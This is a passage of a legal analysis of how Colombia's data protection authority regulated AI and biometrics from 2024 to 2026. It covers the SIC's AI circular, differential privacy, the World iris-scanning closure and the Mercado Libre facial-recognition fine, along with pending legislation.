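If 40% say yes, then 0.5*p* = 0.15 and *p* = 30%. Counting people gives the same result. About 500 people answer at random, and 250 of them say yes. The other 150 yes answers come from the 500 who told the truth, and 150 is 30% of 500.

A yes answer reveals little about the person who gave it. People who missed a payment say yes with probability 75%, and everyone else does with probability 25%. Of the 400 people who say yes, only about 225 have missed a payment, so any of them can plausibly deny having missed one.

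A method gives local differential privacy at level *ε* if changing a person's true answer changes the probability of any reported answer by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. Here the factor is 75/25 = 3, so *ε* is about 1.1. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but less precise results. With 1,000 people, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone told the truth. Gauthier calls *ε* a privacy budget and notes that it can depend on how sensitive the data are. The circular sets no value for *ε*, so a company could add a trivial amount of noise and still describe its method as differentially private.

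The technique would only partly help the lender. During training, it could limit how much any one profile affects the model and add noise to the result, which would make it harder to extract a person's details later. It would not authorise the lender to copy the profiles, and the lender would still need to know who an applicant is when deciding whether to lend to them.

### Legal force and Circular 003

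Companies have a duty to obey the SIC's instructions, so the SIC can punish a breach of the circular. A company could argue that parts of the circular create new duties instead of helping it comply with existing ones.

The SIC gave such a company some help one day later. It wrote in External Circular 003 of 22 August 2024, *Instrucciones para los administradores societarios*, that circulars are not meant to repeat exactly what the law provides, but to "extend and update" legal concepts as technology and business change. An agency that supervises new technology needs some freedom of this kind. But Colombia regulates fundamental rights by statutory law, and a judge may be reluctant to let the SIC extend one by circular.

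A challenge to the impact study requirement seems the most likely to succeed, because Law 1581 does not expressly require such a study. Circular 002 requires one for high-risk AI, while Circular 003 only suggests one for high-risk projects in general. A court could accept the AI requirement as a stricter special rule. The SIC could also defend it as part of demonstrated accountability, and had ordered Facebook to carry out similar assessments in 2019. The requirement is probably defensible, but a fine based on it alone would be easier to challenge than one for collecting data without authorization.

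Circular 003 also makes it harder for managers to leave compliance to technical staff. It instructs company directors to monitor their data policies and strengthen security, and suggests that they appoint a person or department responsible for personal data. Directors become jointly responsible for processing when they determine its purposes or essential means together with the company. Board membership alone would not make the lender's directors responsible, but the SIC could treat them as controllers alongside the company if they personally decided to build the model on scraped profiles.

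### High risk, explanations and human review

Circular 002 does not define high risk, so a lender must decide for itself whether it needs an impact study, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it does not. The SIC could have drawn on the European Union's AI regulation, which the Constitutional Court had just described and which lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A fixed list would have given companies more certainty but would have needed updating as new uses appeared.

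The circular also gives people no right to an explanation of an AI decision or to human review of it. A loan applicant rejected by an AI model can ask how the lender processes their data and have mistakes corrected. But the lender has no clear duty to reveal which factors lowered the applicant's score, and none of the circular's instructions requires an employee to reconsider the result. The applicant might argue that the score is itself personal data and must therefore be verifiable and understandable. That argument is plausible, but it relies on a rule about data quality to regulate how decisions are made.

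Colombia had already endorsed stronger principles in May 2019, when it adhered to the OECD's recommendations on AI. According to the Corte Constitucional's summary, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result, using simple information about the factors and logic behind it. The recommendations are not legally binding, and the SIC did not turn this one into an instruction.

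### The reliance on consent

The best case for requiring consent comes from the SIC's own account of scraping. Someone who publishes a profile to find work has not agreed to let a lender judge their finances by it, and if they delete the profile, the lender still has its copy. A consent requirement is also relatively simple for the SIC to investigate, because it can ask for proof of authorization without understanding how the model works.

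The main objection is that the lender has no relationship with most of the 200,000 people and no easy way to ask them for authorization. European data law sometimes lets a company rely on its legitimate interests if they outweigh the effect on the people concerned, but Law 1581 has no equivalent general exception. A strict rule may therefore favour large platforms, which can request authorization when users open an account, over smaller companies that must find data elsewhere. Users who accept long terms to keep an account may not have made much of a choice either.

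In some cases, consent also protects the people whose data trains a model but not the people it is used to assess. If the lender trained its model only on volunteers' data, it would satisfy the authorization rule for the training data, but the model could still be unfair to an applicant who resembles a group of volunteers with poor repayment records. That applicant could refuse to let the lender process their data, but would probably have to give up the loan. Accuracy rules and a good impact study could reduce the unfairness, but more consent from the volunteers would not.

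## Biometric cases, new instructions and stalled legislation, August 2024 to December 2026

On 20 August 2024, the day before it issued its AI circular, the SIC announced charges against World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, whose project gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans. The case ended with the permanent closure of the project's data operations in Colombia. In the same period, the SIC acted against an online marketplace and a housing complex over facial recognition.

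### The order to close World

World, formerly Worldcoin, offers people a way to prove online that they are human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. A participant looks into a device called an Orb, which photographs the iris. The system converts the image into an alphanumeric code, checks that the same person has not already joined, and issues a credential, the World ID. Knobloch's *Data protection violation* dates the project's start in Colombia to May 2024. By September 2025 nearly two million people there had registered, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.

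According to CriptoFácil's *Colombia presenta cargos contra Worldcoin por violación de privacidad*, the SIC investigated whether the companies had collected biometric data without adequate consent and whether they kept it secure. In Resolution 78798 of 3 October 2025, it found five breaches of Law 1581. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*, writes that the companies lacked a data policy that met the law, a procedure for handling people's requests, adequate security and valid authorization, and that they had not clearly explained what they would do with the images. The SIC ordered immediate and permanent closure and the deletion of all sensitive data, including the iris codes.

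Law 1581 lets the SIC permanently close only operations that process sensitive data. The SIC's announcement, as Knobloch quotes it, tied the closure to the collection of biometric data, but Moss describes a ban on any processing of personal data in Colombia. The difference may be small for a project that people join by iris scan. But if the resolution bans all processing of personal data, the companies could argue that the SIC exceeded its power.

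World announced an appeal and said that it could keep operating until the SIC decided it. If World was right, the closure, though ordered as immediate, had no effect for eight and a half months. President Gustavo Petro publicly welcomed the order before the appeal was decided. The official who decided the appeal worked in an agency whose head the President appoints, but Petro's comment does not show that he influenced the outcome.

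The Delegation upheld the order in full in Resolution 45710 of 18 June 2026. This ended the administrative process, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*, a note by the law firm Castillo Grau Abogados. The companies could still ask a court to annul the decision. Neither Moss nor the law firm reports a lawsuit or confirmation that the companies had stopped scanning and deleted the codes. The SIC may find deletion hard to verify, especially if the companies keep the codes on servers abroad.

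### Payment and free consent

The SIC held that consent to biometric processing must be freely given and that companies cannot make it depend on "economic incentives that affect a person's will". World replied that users confirm their consent several times and that the tokens are optional and separate from verification.

The reply about tokens only partly answers the objection. A person may be able to have the scan and decline the tokens, but the SIC is concerned about people who have the scan because they want the tokens. Decree 1377 of 2013 also forbids making any activity conditional on supplying sensitive data. World could argue that the decree does not apply because someone who refuses a payment loses nothing they had before. That reading seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the consent was free.

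One argument for allowing payment is that adults make many risky decisions for money, and a ban on paying for data does not stop companies from collecting it without paying. However, people cannot replace an iris as they would a stolen password, so someone short of money this month may accept a risk that lasts for life. Finance Colombia, which Moss publishes, had earlier reported allegations that World targeted vulnerable people.

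The SIC's test is also vague. Any payment large enough to attract participants affects their will to some extent, and the agency doesn't say in its public statement how large an incentive would be acceptable. A company that wanted to offer users a small discount for registering a fingerprint would have little guidance.

The order against World also rests on the SIC's finding that the companies had not properly explained their purposes, since authorization must be informed as well as free. In January 2025 Brazil had taken the narrower step of barring World from paying for scans. The same measure in Colombia would have dealt with the incentive but not with the missing information, policies and security.

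### Whether an iris code is personal data

World says it stores no biometric data. According to Biometric Update, the company says its system processes images locally, deletes them within seconds and creates an anonymised user. The SIC accepts encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing a name with a code) and fragmentation (splitting data into separate pieces) as legitimate safeguards. But it holds that biometric data are not anonymous if the system can still single out an individual.

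The product's purpose supports the SIC's view. Suppose a woman registers in Bogotá in May and tries to register again in Medellín in June. To reject the second attempt, the system must match both scans to the same eye. That match distinguishes her from every other user, even if nobody at the company knows her name and no single server holds her whole code.

Law 1581 protects data about a person whom others can identify. World's best argument is that an eye can be recognised without identifying its owner, and a thief who stole one fragment of a code might learn nothing from it. But anyone able to run the check for duplicates could scan a person they already knew and find out whether that person had registered, which would link the code to a name.

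World would have needed authorization for the scan itself, even if the codes were anonymous and the image was deleted a few seconds later, because the law counts collection as processing. The status of the codes matters more for the deletion order, because if they were anonymous, the companies could claim that they held no personal data to delete.

World also complained that the SIC had based its evaluation on outdated policies and technologies. If the companies had since fixed the faults, they would have had a fair argument against *permanent* closure. The fixes would have been less help to people who had already had their irises scanned under the earlier terms.

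### Facial recognition at Mercado Libre

Mercado Libre, an online marketplace, demanded a facial scan from a user who had held an account for years and could confirm their identity by telephone and email. The company refused to remove the requirement and kept the user out of the account. The user complained to the SIC and asked for access without giving biometric data.

Morales Torres (2025), in *Biometría bajo la lupa*, describes the case based on a seminar that July, where Carolina García Molina, the SIC's director of data protection investigations, was one of the speakers. Mercado Libre argued that it needed to prevent identity theft and did not force anyone to use facial recognition, because users could choose a QR code or Google's authenticator app instead. The SIC's lawyers and forensic engineers went through the company's sign-up and login process step by step and did not accept this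 defence.

The SIC fined Mercado Libre 214.4 million pesos, or about $54,000, less than a tenth of the legal maximum. It also ordered the company to remove any step that required biometric data to open or use an account, and to offer several ways of proving identity. The appeal was still pending at the time of the seminar. In April 2026 the SIC listed the case among its sanctions.

García Molina argued that the law treats the processing of sensitive data as an exception, while companies were using it as a general solution to fraud. She did not object to biometrics as such. The user had bought and sold on the platform without a facial scan, so the scan could not be necessary for the service. Mercado Libre's own list of alternatives supported the SIC on necessity, because it showed that the company could check identity in other ways.

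Mercado Libre could comply with its order by giving users a real choice and keeping facial recognition for those who wanted it, but World could not do the same because its product depends on iris scans. This difference, together with the larger number of breaches the SIC found at World, helps explain why it treated the two companies so differently.

The SIC applied similar reasoning to a housing complex in Bogotá that used facial recognition at its entrance. In Resolution 52185 of 2025, the Directorate of Habeas Data ordered the complex to delete the facial data of residents who had asked it to, and to provide another way in. El País' *La SIC ordena a un conjunto residencial eliminar datos de reconocimiento facial* (2026) reported the order in July 2026. A few days later, Semana's *La SIC prohíbe exigir datos biométricos para ingresar a conjuntos residenciales* (2026) presented it as new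 rules for every complex in the country.

The order binds only the complex that received it, but other complexes would be unwise to ignore it, because they are subject to the same law and the SIC has received many complaints about them. An ordinary photograph taken by a doorman does not necessarily cause the same problem. García Molina explained that the SIC treats a photograph as biometric only when technology is used to establish from it exactly who someone is.

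### Identity checks under Law 2573

Banks, insurers and payment companies cannot always easily follow the Mercado Libre decision. García Molina said that the Superintendencia Financiera's own security rules call for biometrics in some cases, and that the two agencies had not yet coordinated their requirements. She said that an insurer does not breach Law 1581 by taking a fingerprint for a specific purpose if a special rule requires it, but that the insurer must still be open about the purpose and keep the data secure.

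Law 2573 of 2026 protects people whose credit records are damaged when a thief takes out a loan or telephone contract in their name. Article 5 requires telecommunications operators and financial institutions to have adequate digital measures for verifying customers' identities and documents. The SIC and the Superintendencia Financiera must coordinate with the technology ministry to regulate how companies handle reports of identity theft and which identification methods they use.

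The SIC opened a consultation on 8 September 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Colombia SIC opens consultation on identity verification systems* (2026). The agency asked how accurate and reliable the available technologies are, what they cost and what risks they pose to people's rights. It scheduled working sessions for October, a draft protocol for 2 November and final rules for 20 November.

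Choosing how to verify customers' identity is the difficult part. If a telephone company asks only for an identity card number, fraud is easy and the victim ends up with the bad credit record. Requiring a facial scan reduces this risk but excludes people who refuse. A protocol that required strong identification but let customers choose the method would be consistent with the Mercado Libre decision. Making facial scans compulsory would conflict with the SIC's own reading of the law, unless the agencies could show that Law 2573 authorised it.

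The SIC also drafted changes to its *Circular Única*, which compiles its standing instructions. Forvis Mazars' *La Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio publica proyecto de resolución* lists changes that cover identity theft, wrongful credit reports and duties under the national register of databases.

### Investigations into Meta and Grok

The cases against World, Mercado Libre and the housing complex all concern biometric identification. Software that matches faces or irises may use AI, but the SIC acted because of how these organisations obtained data and what they demanded from people. It did not punish them for training a model or using one to make decisions about people.

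According to the SIC's handover report of April 2026, the agency had opened two investigations that concern AI more directly, one into Meta, the owner of Facebook, over AI training and one into the chatbot Grok over sexualised images. The report records no sanction in either. Apart from World and Mercado Libre, the only companies it names as sanctioned over personal data are Movistar and Claro, which had made sales approaches to people on a do-not-contact register. The report does not describe most of the more than 110 data sanctions it counts, so a smaller AI case could be among them, but the agency would probably have mentioned its first sanction over AI.

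The Meta case could test the consent rule in the SIC's 2024 AI circular. Unlike a company that scrapes strangers' profiles, Meta can ask its users for permission when they log in. It would have to show that users gave informed authorization for AI training, or that one of the law's exceptions applies.

### Instructions on fintech and elections

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Circular Externa No. 001 de 2025*, dated 18 September 2025, covers firms that use digital technology to offer credit, small deposits and similar services. Many of these firms use software to decide who gets a loan. In its response to comments on the draft, the Superintendencia wrote that the instruction "does not regulate automated decisions" and only clarifies what transparency requires when firms use them. It also repeated that firms cannot make a service conditional on sensitive data, so a lending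 app that insists on a facial scan would have the same problem as Mercado Libre.

The circular's emphasis on transparency should help a rejected applicant find out which data the lender used. The circular does not give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision, and the SIC's disclaimer would make it difficult to infer one. The agency also dropped a record-keeping duty that had appeared in the first draft. Without records, it may be harder for a lender to explain an old decision and for the SIC to check the explanation.

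A further circular, 002 of 2025, deals with technology transfer. On 15 January 2026, a few months before the presidential election, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio issued *Circular Externa No. 002 de 2026* (2026), on the use of personal data for political advertising, marketing and canvassing.

The draft of the election circular had told those under the SIC's supervision not to create, use or spread *deepfakes* (synthetic images or recordings that imitate real people). It also warned them about the crime of impersonation, for which Law 2502 of 2025 had increased the penalty when the offender uses AI. The Fundación para el Estado de Derecho, a rule-of-law foundation, objected that the SIC is neither a criminal judge nor a prosecutor, and called the instruction a danger to due process and free expression. The SIC rejected a related comment that public debate and the vote, rather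 than administrative penalties, should control political speech.

The SIC has some basis for acting on deepfakes, because a convincing imitation of a candidate normally uses the candidate's face or voice. But a ban on all deepfakes would also cover obvious satire and videos made with the subject's permission. These have a weaker link to data protection, so the SIC's power to give instructions about them is also weaker. An instruction to obtain authorization before imitating someone would have been easier to defend, although it would still have raised questions about satire.

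### Attempts to change the law

The SIC has itself asked for a new law. As part of the 2025 national AI policy, it published a study that assessed whether Colombia's data rules are sufficient for AI and recommended updates. OlarteMoure's *Personal Data Protection Framework in Relation to AI* summarises the study's finding that AI systems process personal data intensively throughout their life cycle, which creates risks for privacy and habeas data.

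A statutory bill to bring Law 1581 closer to European data protection law entered Congress in August 2025, according to Semana's *La privacidad entra en la era de la IA* (2026). The SIC's handover report says the agency led the effort to get bill 274 of 2025, which would modernise Law 1581, through its first debate. The European regulation requires impact assessments for high-risk processing and gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. Similar provisions in a Colombian statute would give the SIC's requirement of impact studies a firmer legal basis and let it act on decisions that its circulars do not cover. If the statute copied the European rules closely, it would also include their exception for legitimate interests, which would limit the SIC's strict approach to scraping.

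This bill's one-year limit for passage as a statutory law expired in June 2026. Law 1581 was still in force and unreformed that August, so supporters would have to start again in the new Congress. Semana also reports that Congress shelved a proposal for fines of up to 5% of annual revenue for breaches between businesses.

Lawyers whom Semana interviewed did not expect quick progress. Daniel Duque, of the law firm Godoy, noted that the programme of the new President, Abelardo de la Espriella, had no specific proposal on data protection and centred on broad deregulation. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, of Serrano Martínez CMA, also thought early reform unlikely, but because other problems would take priority, not because the government opposed regulation.

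Congress had also not passed a general AI law by December 2026. It archived bill 043 of 2025, which would have regulated AI to ensure "ethical, responsible, competitive and innovative" development, according to the bill's title in the Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Jurídico 52* (2025). The bill's successor is bill 025 of 2026. AI regulation was on the new government's agenda and before Congress in late August 2026, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026).

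An AI law could make the SIC the general supervisor of AI or give that role to another body. If another body got the role, the SIC would probably still keep its authority over personal data in AI systems, because an ordinary law cannot override the statutory law that grants that authority. A company might then answer to the other body for the safety of its model and to the SIC for the data used to train it.

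### The change of superintendent

Cielo Rusinque's handover report gives 25 March 2026 as her last day as Superintendent, although Moss still named her as head of the agency in July. De la Espriella, who took office in August, appointed María Rocío Cortés to the post. On 19 August, Rios (2026) reported in *De la Espriella nombró a la nueva superintendente de Industria y Comercio* that the appointment had drawn criticism because of Cortés's time at the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts.

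The consultation on identity checks began about three weeks later, but Law 2573 required the SIC to regulate the subject, so the consultation is weak evidence of Cortés's own priorities. Her handling of the Meta and Grok investigations would be better evidence. A government that favours deregulation could reduce the effect of Law 1581 and the circulars without repealing any of them, by opening fewer cases.

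In September the Constitutional Court limited the SIC's power to investigate and punish autonomous public bodies, according to El Espectador's *Corte Constitucional limita facultades de la SIC* (2026), which linked the ruling to controversies from Rusinque's term. A limit on punishment would change little in data protection, because the SIC already cannot fine public bodies. If the ruling also covers data investigations, the agency would find it harder to examine the files of bodies such as the Registraduría, which runs elections and issues identity cards.

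Cortés also took over an agency with less money to invest. The SIC's planned investment fell from 145,088 million pesos in 2025 to 75,791 million in 2026 (about $36 million to $19 million). The handover report attributes the drop mainly to lower income from fines, penalties and late-payment interest, which have historically paid for most of the agency's investment. Because the SIC cannot keep its data protection fines, a superintendent who needed to restore the budget would have a financial reason to assign staff to other kinds of cases.
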